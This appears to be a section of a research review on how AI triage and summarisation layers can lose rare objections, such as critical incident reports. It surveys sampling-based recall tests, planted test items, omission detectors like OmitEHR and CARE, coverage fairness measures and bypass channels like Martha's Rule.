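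How much a sample reveals also depends on how much the layer found. In an example from *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reviewers read 1,078 discarded documents and find three relevant ones. This puts the number of relevant documents missed between 60 and 810. Because the review had found about 4,000, its recall is between 83% and 99%, which is good enough for most purposes. If a safety layer had found only 20 critical reports, the same sample would put its recall between 2% and 25%.

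Single estimates of recall also tend to be too high when relevant documents are rare and samples are small. In an example from Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), true recall is 25%, and 3% of the documents the system left behind are relevant. An evaluator who reads 100 retrieved documents and 100 left behind would estimate recall at 31% on average. About once in 20 attempts, the second sample would contain nothing relevant, and the estimate would be 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small, and recommends reporting a range instead of a single estimate.

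With a ranked list, staff can use their time better by dividing the discard pile into bands by rank. They can read more of the reports just below the cutoff, where misses are likely to be common. They can then estimate the misses in each band separately and add them up. They still need to read some reports from the bottom of the list, because a model may give a very low score to a kind of danger it doesn't recognise.

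### Losses outside the discard pile

A clean discard pile doesn't prove that the whole process works. Redgrave LLP, a US law firm, compared two reviews of about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioids. One used generative AI, and the other used 24 people with older software that learned from their decisions. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence about whether a company had followed the rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances.

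In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron describes how the researchers checked the human team's work. They found no relevant documents in a sample of the discard pile, which implied 100% recall. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing the team's decisions. By that measure, the team had found only 64% of the relevant documents, while the AI review had found 88%.

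Reviewers had opened the missing documents, which weren't in the discard pile, and wrongly marked them as irrelevant. The software had then learned from those mistakes. The expert judged 73 of the 1,000 documents relevant, so the team had missed about 26 of them. That is under 3% of the sample, so a review can lose more than a third of the relevant documents even when almost everything it rejects is irrelevant.

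A hospital could have the same problem if a model discards some reports and a junior colleague dismisses others. It could also lose reports at an earlier stage. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a keyword search with 50% recall, followed by a review with 70% recall. Together they find only 35% of the relevant documents, but a test of the review alone would show 70%.

*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018) sets out a better test. Under the order, a side that uses such software must draw 500 documents its reviewers judged relevant, 500 they judged irrelevant and 2,000 the software kept them from reading. An expert then reads all 3,000 in one mixed batch without knowing which group each document came from.

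ACEDS applies these sample sizes to an invented collection of five million documents.

| | Judged relevant | Judged irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents in the sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant ones in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A test of the unread documents alone would accept the reviewers' 250,000 as correct and add 80,000 missed ones, for a recall of 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Real reviews can show gaps nearly as large. In five comparisons from a 2024 study that ACEDS cites, sampling only the discard pile made recall look 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the fuller test did. Judges in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices have since rejected proposals to sample only that pile.

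The chicken order describes an estimated recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it also calls for considering whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. An overseer should consider this too, because missing the only report about a faulty pump could be disastrous, even though missing 50 more copies of a parking complaint does little harm.

All these tests depend on the person who reads the sample. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that recall estimates are meaningful only if the judgements behind them are independent of the process under test. But an independent reader can still make mistakes. When the Redgrave researchers showed their expert the AI's reasons for disagreeing with him, he changed his mind about ten documents he had called irrelevant. If he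 was right the second time, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents. Cameron points out that the AI may have been persuasive rather than right, and that nobody tested whether its reasons could also have led him to reverse correct decisions.

The legal method needs to be adapted for summaries, because summarizing doesn't produce a separate set of rejected documents. Staff could draw raw reports at random and check whether each one expresses criticism and whether someone who read only the summary would know what it said. They would need to decide beforehand how to count an objection that the summary softened.

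### Planting test items

Staff who read random reports spend nearly all their time on ordinary ones. If 1% of reports are critical, they would have to read about 5,000 to find 50 critical ones. Planting test items avoids this. Staff write reports that everyone agrees are critical, mix them into the incoming stream and count how many reach the overseer:

recall on planted items = planted items that come out ÷ planted items put in

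If 45 of 50 planted items get through the triage layer, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. Even if all 50 get through, the layer could still be dropping up to 6% of such items, by the rule of thumb for samples with no misses (3 ÷ 50).

Airports use the same idea to test the people who screen luggage. In a technique called threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Airports have the advantage of knowing roughly what they are looking for, whereas nobody can list the objections that hospital staff will raise next year.

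The main weakness is that planted items may not resemble real ones. A test writer might put "the infusion pump delivered ten times the set dose", while a tired nurse might put "pump playing up again, had to redo the sums". Suppose half of the real critical reports are as clear as the planted ones and the other half are vague. If the layer catches 90% of the clear reports and 40% of the vague ones, its true recall is 65%, but the test will produce an estimate near 90%. Planting 5,000 items instead of 50 would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

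An office can make its test reports more realistic by reusing old reports with the names, dates and devices changed. But it can reuse only those that somebody noticed at the time, and a model trained on the office's records may have learned to recognise them. The test reports should also cover many problems, because testing 50 versions of the pump report reveals little more than testing one.

Planted items can also change the result of the test. If ten of them describe the same fault and arrive in the same batch, the layer may treat the fault as a trend and pass it on, even though it would have dropped a single report. Planting one item per batch avoids this. Someone also has to remove the planted items before the overseer acts on them, or the hospital may withdraw a working pump.

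Staff should count the items that reach the overseer, not just those that pass the first stage. Anthropic's published figures on planted transcripts, for example, cover only the first stage.

Planted items show only how a layer handles dangers that the testers thought of. Randomly sampling what the layer discarded is much less efficient, but it can turn up a kind of report that nobody expected.

### Searching the source for missing facts

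Software can also start from the source and look for important facts that a summary lacks. It has to work out which facts matter and whether the summary contains them.

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to check AI summaries of hospital stays. It learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. The researchers collected notes from 5,000 admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's summary of that admission and recorded whether the summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or omitted it. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would have drawn on.

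For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences in the notes that seem most important. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and OmitEHR flags those it doesn't cover:

possible omissions = the 100 top-ranked sentences, minus those the summary covers

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 (56%) as clinically meaningful. When GPT-5-mini chose the important sentences instead, they confirmed 83 of 250 (33%). OmitEHR costs 3 to 13 cents and takes less than 20 seconds per summary.

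These results show how often the flagged sentences really were omissions, but not what share of all omissions OmitEHR found. To measure that share, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. OmitEHR checks only the 100 top-ranked sentences, which suggests that it misses many omissions. In the test data, GPT-5-mini matched an average of about 220 sentences per admission to the clinician's summary. On average, the top 100 contained only 52% of an admission's matched sentences.

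OmitEHR also learns from what clinicians included, which is not always what they should have included. If doctors rarely mention a nurse's objection to sending a patient home, the model will learn that such sentences don't matter and won't flag an AI summary that leaves one out. The Canadian hospital's ranking model could inherit its specialists' blind spots in the same way. If an office trained a checker on old briefings that played down disagreements, the checker would learn to ignore dissent.

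COVERAGE-TRACE, from Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary depends on a chosen fact in the source. Someone else has to decide which facts matter. The method changes the fact in the source, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. In one example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" becomes "nearly two thirds". A summary that mentions three quarters should become less likely, while the probability of one that omits the schools' performance should hardly change.

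Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here X is the original source, X′ is the altered one and S is the summary. The function ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the summary's tokens. A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests that it doesn't.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact, such as the reason for a decision, and the other left it out. They averaged Δ over up to three different replacements for each fact. Given one complete and one incomplete summary chosen at random, the method identified the incomplete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. The best method that did not alter the source was right 64% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

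The method is also sensitive to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. With a single replacement per fact, it scored 71% to 78%. After the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, it scored only 59% to 62%, not much better than guessing. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so an office could skip inventing plausible alternatives.

COVERAGE-TRACE can't discover a forgotten pump report, because somebody has to choose which fact to look for first. It could be more useful with planted items, where the testers already know the fact.

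### Comparing groups

An overseer can check whether a layer reflects some groups better than others, instead of looking for individual omissions. Mahajan did this with clusters of Canadian responses, and the DeliberationBank study used a trained judge to do it with people who held unusual opinions. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed two general formulas for this.

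Their software splits a summary into simple statements, then estimates the probability that each source document supports each statement. A document's coverage is the average of those probabilities. Let p be the average coverage of all the documents, pₖ the average for group k and K the number of groups. Equal Coverage measures how uneven a single summary is:

EC = (1/K) × the sum over all groups of |p − pₖ|

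Suppose day staff and night staff each write 20 reports. The average day report supports 30% of the statements in the summary, and the average night report supports 10%. The overall average is 20%, so each group differs from it by ten percentage points, and EC is ten points. If the two groups had equal coverage, EC would be zero.

Coverage Parity measures whether the same group loses out again and again. For every document, the software subtracts the average coverage for that batch from the document's own coverage. It then pools these differences across all the summaries, and Cₖ is the pool for group k:

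CP = (1/K) × the sum over all groups of |average of Cₖ|

If the summary favours day staff by the same amount every week, CP is also ten points. If it favours day staff one week and night staff the next, the differences cancel out and CP is zero, although EC is still ten points every week. An overseer who makes an important decision from one week's summary should therefore care more about EC.

An older measure requires a summary to give each group space in proportion to its share of the documents, so it penalises a summary for mentioning a common complaint only once. In 25 cases where the older measure and Equal Coverage disagreed about a summary of product reviews, people's ratings matched Equal Coverage 17 times and the older measure 8 times.

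Li and colleagues tested 13 models, all now old, and found that almost all of them favoured some groups over others. Most covered negative product reviews better than positive ones. But they also tended to favour whichever opinion dominated a batch, which puts a lone critic among satisfied customers at a disadvantage.

In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) then used the two formulas to train models. They produced several summaries of the same documents, some after removing a tenth of the documents, all from one group, and trained models to prefer the summary with the best EC to the one with the worst. Across three small models, CP fell by 62% to 73%, but EC fell by only 12% to 21%. After training, the models mostly stopped favouring the same group every time, but individual summaries were still almost as uneven as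 before.

More measures have made the results harder to compare. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) applied five fairness measures to summaries of political news and found that mid-sized models often did better than the largest ones, whereas the 2024 study had found that larger models were generally fairer within most families. One of the five measures rewards sentences with a neutral tone, so a model could score higher by softening an angry objection.

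Aghaebe and colleagues describe how this research has shifted from covering social and demographic groups to covering opinions. Cunningham and colleagues went further in their study of parliamentary debates by scoring every speaker separately. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because a group's average can hide the loss of a single report.

Equal Coverage can miss softening too, because it measures whether a document supports the statements in the summary. A letter that reads "do not launch until someone replaces the valve" supports the statement "a respondent raised a concern about the valve", and so do milder letters about the valve. A vague summary can therefore score better than one that reports the demand to stop the launch.

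### Why reported omission rates differ so much

Published omission rates for AI summaries in medicine range from 3–4% to 47%, according to *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for flagging likely errors in such summaries. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. The 47% is the share of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits that had at least one omission. If a summary should contain 18 important facts and a model has a 3.5% chance of omitting each one, about 47% of its summaries will lack at least one fact. That model's omission rate could be reported as either 3.5% or 47%, depending on whether researchers count facts or summaries.

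Some studies report the total number of omissions instead. Lin and colleagues cite one in which clinicians found 46 omissions in 147 summaries of patient charts. That is 31 per 100 summaries, but the total doesn't show whether 46 summaries had one omission each or a few summaries had most of them.

The kind of text matters as well. Bedi and colleagues used one model to summarize five kinds of text and another to label omissions, with the same definition throughout. A source sentence counted as an omission if it belonged in a good summary but the AI summary didn't reflect it.

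| Source | How many times longer than the summary | Sentences labelled as omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 1.6 | 9.3% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 1.8 | 11.4% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 6.7 | 48.6% |
| Notes used for a discharge summary | 10.0 | 61.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9 | 43.5% |

The highest rate is more than six times the lowest, although the summarising model, the definition and the judge were the same throughout. The three sources that the model had to shorten most have by far the highest rates. The definition is also generous, since the labelling model must have marked at least 61% of the sentences in the discharge notes as worth reflecting in summaries a tenth of their length. A stricter definition would have produced a much lower rate from the same summaries.

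Experts also disagree about what counts as an omission. At least one clinician confirmed 141 omissions from OmitEHR, but both clinicians confirmed only 71 of them. The average number per summary is 5.6 if one vote is enough and 2.8 if both are required. When Bedi and colleagues compared omission labels on two of their collections, the AI's labels matched the clinicians' less closely (F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.66) than two clinicians' labels matched each other (0.85 and 0.72).

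Finally, people find more omissions when they have suggestions about where to look. Given OmitEHR's suggestions, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, or 96%. That is about twice the 47% in the emergency-visit study, though the two studies used different models and kinds of summary.

An overseer therefore shouldn't choose between two products because one advertises an omission rate of 4% and the other 40%. A better comparison would run both on the same reports and have the same people count the omissions, without telling them which product wrote which summary.

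## What helps objections get through, and what does it cost?

The most developed safeguard, CARE, shows readers the source sentences that a summary seems to have left out. In tests it recovered about nine in ten omissions, but on long documents readers had to read most of the source to see them. Less demanding measures, such as telling the model how common each opinion is, prevent particular kinds of loss. Nobody has yet shown that any of these safeguards reliably preserves an objection raised by only one person in a thousand.

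### How CARE chooses what to show

Bedi and colleagues built CARE for medical summaries. It leaves the summary alone and highlights sentences in the source. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, rates whether each source sentence belongs in a good summary and whether the summary covers it. The judge gives each rating five times, and CARE averages the answers into scores from 0 to 1. It shows a sentence only if both scores pass their thresholds, τ and γ:

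importance ≥ τ and (1 − coverage) ≥ γ

In one test document, a conversation between a doctor and a man with heart failure, τ was 0.15 and γ was 0.05. The doctor's greeting was missing from the summary but scored zero for importance, so CARE didn't show it. The patient's admission that he sometimes eats salty food scored 0.9 for importance, but the summary already covered it. The doctor's remark that there were no vision problems scored 0.5 for importance and was missing from the summary, so CARE showed it. In all, CARE showed six of the conversation's 38 turns, including both true omissions.

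To set the thresholds, developers choose the largest average share of omissions they are willing to leave hidden, which was 15% in the main tests. They also need a set of documents with labelled omissions. Software tries 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from the pair that shows everything towards stricter ones. For each pair, it runs a statistical test of whether the labelled documents rule out an average above 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails, then picks the passing pair that shows the least text. If later documents resemble the labelled ones, the average share of hidden omissions will stay at or below 15%, with 95% confidence.

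The test needs at least 19 labelled documents, because with fewer it can't reach 95% confidence even if CARE misses nothing. With 50 to 100 labelled documents, readers have to check close to the minimum amount of text.

Developers have to set the two thresholds together. Suppose a document has 100 omissions, and the importance threshold alone would show 90 of them. Adding a coverage threshold might remove 20 of those 90 because the judge wrongly marks them as covered by the summary. CARE would then hide 30% of the omissions, twice the limit. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold this way, the average share of hidden omissions was 19% to 50%, above the limit on all five collections of documents. Using importance alone keeps the guarantee, but readers then have to check important sentences that the summary already covers. On doctor-patient conversations, they would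 have had to read 57% of the source instead of 29%.

### How much readers have to check

With the limit at 15%, CARE recovered 89% to 92% of omissions but showed 26% to 72% of the source.

| Source | Share of source shown | Omissions recovered | Documents with an omission still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 26% | 90% | 3% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 29% | 89% | 12% |
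| Notes from a hospital stay | 62% | 90% | 63% |
| Notes used for a discharge summary | 66% | 91% | 94% |
| Biomedical articles | 72% | 92% | 56% |

The discharge notes averaged 359 sentences, and CARE showed 236 of them. Much of that reading load comes from the broad definition of an omission, which covered 61% of the sentences. Any system that recovers 90% of these omissions must show at least 55% of the source.

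The last column matters most to an overseer worried about a single objection. An average set of discharge notes had about 219 omissions, so a 15% limit would allow about 33 to stay hidden. The limit also treats every omission alike, so leaving out a sentence about a faulty pump counts the same as leaving out one about lunch. Developers could give severe omissions more weight, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights.

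CARE also marks summary sentences that the source doesn't support, and it uses a stricter kind of limit for these. On average, no more than 15% of documents should contain even one unsupported sentence that it missed. The same kind of limit on omissions would work better for lone objections, but readers of long documents would have to check considerably more text.

### What the guarantee leaves out

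The guarantee covers an average, so CARE can meet it while failing one group badly. Suppose 95% of a hospital's documents come from day staff and 5% from night staff. If CARE hides 10% of the omissions in the day staff's documents and 80% of those in the night staff's, the overall average is only 13.5%.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the documents change, for example when a hospital opens a new kind of clinic. Bedi and colleagues tested this by applying thresholds from one collection to another. The average share of hidden omissions stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. That is reassuring, but all five collections were medical or biomedical, and an office that switched from incident reports to complaints would need to recalibrate.

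Finally, the guarantee depends on who labelled the omissions. GPT-5 labelled them, using a human-written summary of each document to judge what mattered, so CARE could miss whatever the summary writers overlooked, as OmitEHR could. Two clinicians also labelled a small sample of the doctor-patient conversations. CARE hid 3.3% of the omissions in that sample by GPT-5's labels, but 6.7% and 21.0% by the clinicians' labels, so one of the two clinicians would have judged it to be over the limit.

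### Did it help clinicians?

Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper did 75 reviews, 37 of them with an earlier version of CARE. They highlighted missing content and edited the summaries. Coverage of omissions was 79.0% with CARE and 50.4% without it, and the average review took about 11 minutes either way.

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE showed, whether or not the clinician responded to it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). An AI checked 70 of the edited summaries and found that editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without CARE. CARE therefore showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no evidence that more of the missing content reached the final summaries.

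CARE costs from less than a cent to 87 cents per document, mostly for rating importance. OmitEHR, from Lin and colleagues, avoids that expense by using a small trained model to rate importance. It cost about a sixth as much as having an AI judge rate every sentence, and the number of coverage checks doesn't grow with the length of the record. An office can also set how many sentences it checks to fit its staff's time, but it gets no guarantee about how many omissions remain hidden.

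### Counting opinions before summarising

Another measure, changing the prompt, takes far fewer resources. The basic prompt in *REFER* asks the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflects those numbers.

The gains were small and depended on the model. One measure compares the balance of opinion in the summary with the balance in the source, and lower scores are better. Combining the counting prompt with an instruction to think step by step improved GPT-4o-mini's score on product reviews from 30.2 to 25.9. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and a small Llama model's score got worse, from 25.5 to 30.0. In one example, the Llama model skipped the counting.

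Giving the model the true counts worked best. Governments often have these counts already, because many consultation forms ask people to tick "agree" or "disagree", and ordinary software can count the ticks without error. But the smaller side made up at least a quarter of every batch in these tests, so the results don't show whether a lone objection would get through.

Aghaebe and colleagues went further in their experiment with film reviews by weighing the opinions before a model wrote the summary. One model recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about seven fixed aspects, such as the script and the visuals. Software then looked for the set of verdicts that disagreed least with the reviews taken together.

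The method raised an AI judge's score for coverage of the critics' opinions from 1.5 to 6.9 out of ten with a small Llama model, but the score stayed at about 7 with a larger Qwen model. The researchers read summaries of 50 films themselves and saw much the same pattern. The method could therefore suit a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep records private, but it offers little to an office with a strong model.

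This method can still lose a lone objection. If nine critics praise the visuals and one dislikes them, a verdict of "good" contradicts one review and "bad" contradicts nine, so software that only counts contradictions will choose "good". The seven aspects also don't cover everything a critic might say. If the tenth critic had warned that a flashing scene could cause seizures, the software would record only a negative opinion of the visuals.

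### Choosing a sample for the model to read

When there are too many responses for a model to process, an office can choose which ones to give it. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, label each opinion by sentiment, emotion and topic, then choose a sample with the same mix of labels as the whole collection. With samples of 20, their three methods scored 0.65 to 0.68 for preserving the collection's topics, compared with 0.57 for a random sample. The methods also cut the text the model had to process by about 97.5%.

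Proportional samples can be worse than random ones at including rare objections. Suppose five of 1,000 reports concern infusion pumps. Their proportional share of a 20-report sample is 0.1, which rounds to zero. Two of the three methods treat that number as a maximum, so they would exclude all five pump reports. A random sample of 20 would include at least one about 10% of the time.

An office looking for hazards could instead sample evenly, taking one report from each topic, however few it has. A pump report would then always be included, provided the software had recognised pumps as a separate topic. Marozzo and Iannicelli didn't test this, and they leave minority viewpoints to future work.

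### Copying fields and linking claims

Ordinary software can prevent some kinds of softening by copying text that doesn't need to be rewritten by a language model. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a tool that turns industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew. In the first version, a language model wrote everything. Every summary was in the correct file format, but none had all the required sections filled in.

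The developers then checked whether the log already contained the value of each field in the summary. It did for more than half of the fields, including the time, the severity and the operator's description. Code now copies these from the log. If the model supplies a different severity, the code keeps the original and records the attempted change. An operator's "do not restart until someone replaces the valve" therefore appears in the summary word for word.

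The share of summaries with every required section rose from 0% to 47%, then to 73%, then to 100%. Most of the later improvement came from adding explicit entries for sections with nothing to report, so that readers can tell a quiet shift from a software fault. But the test used only 15 invented logs, and it checked whether sections were complete rather than whether they included every important event.

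The model still decides which section each log entry belongs in, so it could leave an entry out of every section. Comparing the entry numbers in the log with those in the summary would reveal any omissions with little effort. Copying also preserves the reporter's mistakes, such as the unreliable severity ratings that staff entered in the Canadian hospital study.

Links from a summary to its source help readers catch softened objections. *TreeReader* (2025), a tool for reading academic papers, attaches a reference to each key point, and hovering over a reference shows the original passage. Someone who reads "respondents raised questions about the valve" could check the link and find the original demand to stop the launch. But links can't reveal an objection the summary left out, because there is no sentence to link from. The links also have to be correct, and Microsoft describes linking as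 the newest and least validated part of its tool.

ETHOS instead proposes showing readers the parts of public comments that the summary doesn't reflect. Software would group these parts, so that an official could dismiss a cluster of greetings at a glance but notice one about the problems of carers. The article reports no test of the idea, and a lone objection might not form a cluster. Still, it is one of the few measures that could reveal a kind of objection nobody had thought to look for.

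### A way around the layer

People could also have a channel to the overseer that bypasses the AI triage layer. There seems to be no published test of this, but English hospitals have a similar channel that bypasses their clinical teams.

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can call a helpline for an urgent review when they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding.

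NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026. About a third (4,047) helped identify a deteriorating patient, and 524, or about one in every 23 calls, led to a potentially life-saving transfer. Another 2,951 calls dealt with other clinical concerns, such as delayed medication, so many of the remaining calls were useful too. The 143 pilot sites each received roughly five calls a month on average, which seems a modest burden.

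The figures don't show how many of these patients would have received the same care without a call. But 1,781 of the calls came from hospital staff, and a deterioration was identified in 61% of those, compared with about 28% of the others. These staff evidently had well-founded concerns they felt unable to resolve through the usual route.

A bypass can also silently lose objections when people don't know about it or struggle to use it. In a survey of 2,047 people, only 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with higher education were four times as likely to know about it. An evaluation also found barriers for isolated patients and people who have difficulty with the language. An AI triage layer could offer a similar bypass through a button marked "a person must read this". If an office has time to read 20 reports a week and 2% of its 1,000 reporters press the button in a week, those reports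 will take up all of that time.

### False alarms

Because critical items are rare, even a fairly accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model flags nine of the ten critical reports in a batch of 1,000, but also flags 5% of the other 990. Staff will receive about 59 flags, and about 50 of them will be wrong. Moving the cutoff to catch more critical items makes this worse, as happened with the bug reports.

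People who check dozens of pointless flags may start to skip them. In the CARE study, clinicians saw an average of 25 omission flags per review, and only 18% matched a labelled omission. Clinicians' own highlights were no more precise, at 15%. The flags for unsupported statements made little visible difference, since clinicians corrected 51% of the unsupported sentences that CARE flagged and 58% of those it missed.

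Flags can also make people miss things if they stop looking for anything the software hasn't flagged. The study showed no sign of this, and clinicians found more omissions themselves when they had CARE. But each did only 25 reviews, too few to show what happens after months of use. An office could test this by hiding the flags on a random tenth of its documents and comparing what staff find in those with what they find in the rest.

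Asking the summarising model to note anything urgent adds much less to read, and it worked well in the small pilot with six status reports. But a model asked to do this a thousand times a week may flag something as urgent in many ordinary reports.

### Undue weight and forged objections

Giving every objection its own line can make a fringe view look popular. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether exact numbers prevent this. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes one of the experiments, in which 393 people saw how many economists took each side on four questions. The economists largely agreed on two questions and were divided on the other two. About half of the participants also read short comments from both sides, and they were about a third less likely to believe there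 was a consensus. In the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, Koehler calls stating the weight of evidence "an imperfect remedy".

A strong statement of the overall picture may work better than a count. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research suggesting that a strong statement of the evidence could let fringe voices be heard without making a settled question look controversial. A consultation summary could therefore say outright that nearly everyone supported the proposal before quoting the person who objected.

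This problem mainly affects opinions. If one report in 1,000 describes a faulty pump and the other 999 are about falls and medication, those 999 are not evidence that the pump works. Giving the pump report its own line therefore doesn't misrepresent anyone.

Guaranteeing each distinct objection one line in the summary also gives forgers a new opportunity. The forgers in the vaping consultation relied on volume, and this rule would reduce 90,000 copies to a single line. But a forger could use a language model to fill the summary with 500 different invented objections. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of AI in US rulemaking, cites a concern that better style and framing will help more comments get past filters. Well-written forgeries could then displace honest letters that are clumsily written.

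### Proportional space or a guaranteed line?

Researchers disagree about what makes a summary fair. The measures in *REFER* give higher scores to summaries that match the balance of opinion in their source. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instead scores a statement by the share of opinion clusters it covers, so a cluster of three counts as much as a cluster of 300. The paper compares AI-written statements on Swiss ballot proposals with party press releases, using AI agents that stand in for lawmakers.

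US federal agencies must invite comments on proposed rules and answer the significant ones. Significance depends on content, so one engineer's calculation may require an answer even when ten thousand copies of a slogan do not. *DOCKET* found that models tend to miss much of the variety in such comments. Procedural points made up 60% of the claims in comments written by models, compared with 16% in people's comments, and claims from personal experience almost disappeared. *DOCKET* warns that a summary with the same tendency would give an agency only "what the median lawyer would have said". This is an extrapolation, since writing a comment is a different task from summarising a hundred thousand of them.

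Proportional space suits decisions that depend on how many people want something, such as whether to move a bus stop. If 95% of residents want the move, a summary that gives half its length to the other 5% will mislead the council. A guaranteed line suits a search for facts or dangers, where one correct report can settle the matter. For example, the council needs to know that the new stop would block an ambulance entrance, even if only one resident points it out. Many consultations involve both kinds of question, so a single summary may need both proportional space and a guaranteed line.

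ETHOS argues for including points when in doubt, because readers can easily disregard an irrelevant point but can't recover a missing one. But readers can't easily disregard a thousand irrelevant points. If 1,000 incident reports contain 60 distinct concerns, a list with one line for each fits on two pages. If 50,000 consultation responses contain 3,000, the list is as long as a book, so somebody will ask a model to summarise it.

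One compromise is to guarantee a place to any group above a certain size, as in the standard De and colleagues used to choose questions for expert panels. This keeps the list short but guarantees nothing to a person on their own. Another option is to publish a proportional summary with exact counts, followed by a separate list of possible dangers in the reporters' own words, however few people raised them. Staff would have far fewer items to check than if every opinion were guaranteed a line, and the separate heading would make clear that the list doesn't measure popularity.

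Any guarantee also depends on which objections the layer treats as distinct. If it merges "the pump sticks" with "the pump delivered ten times the set dose" under "pump problems", every objection technically has its line, but the overseer doesn't learn about the overdose.
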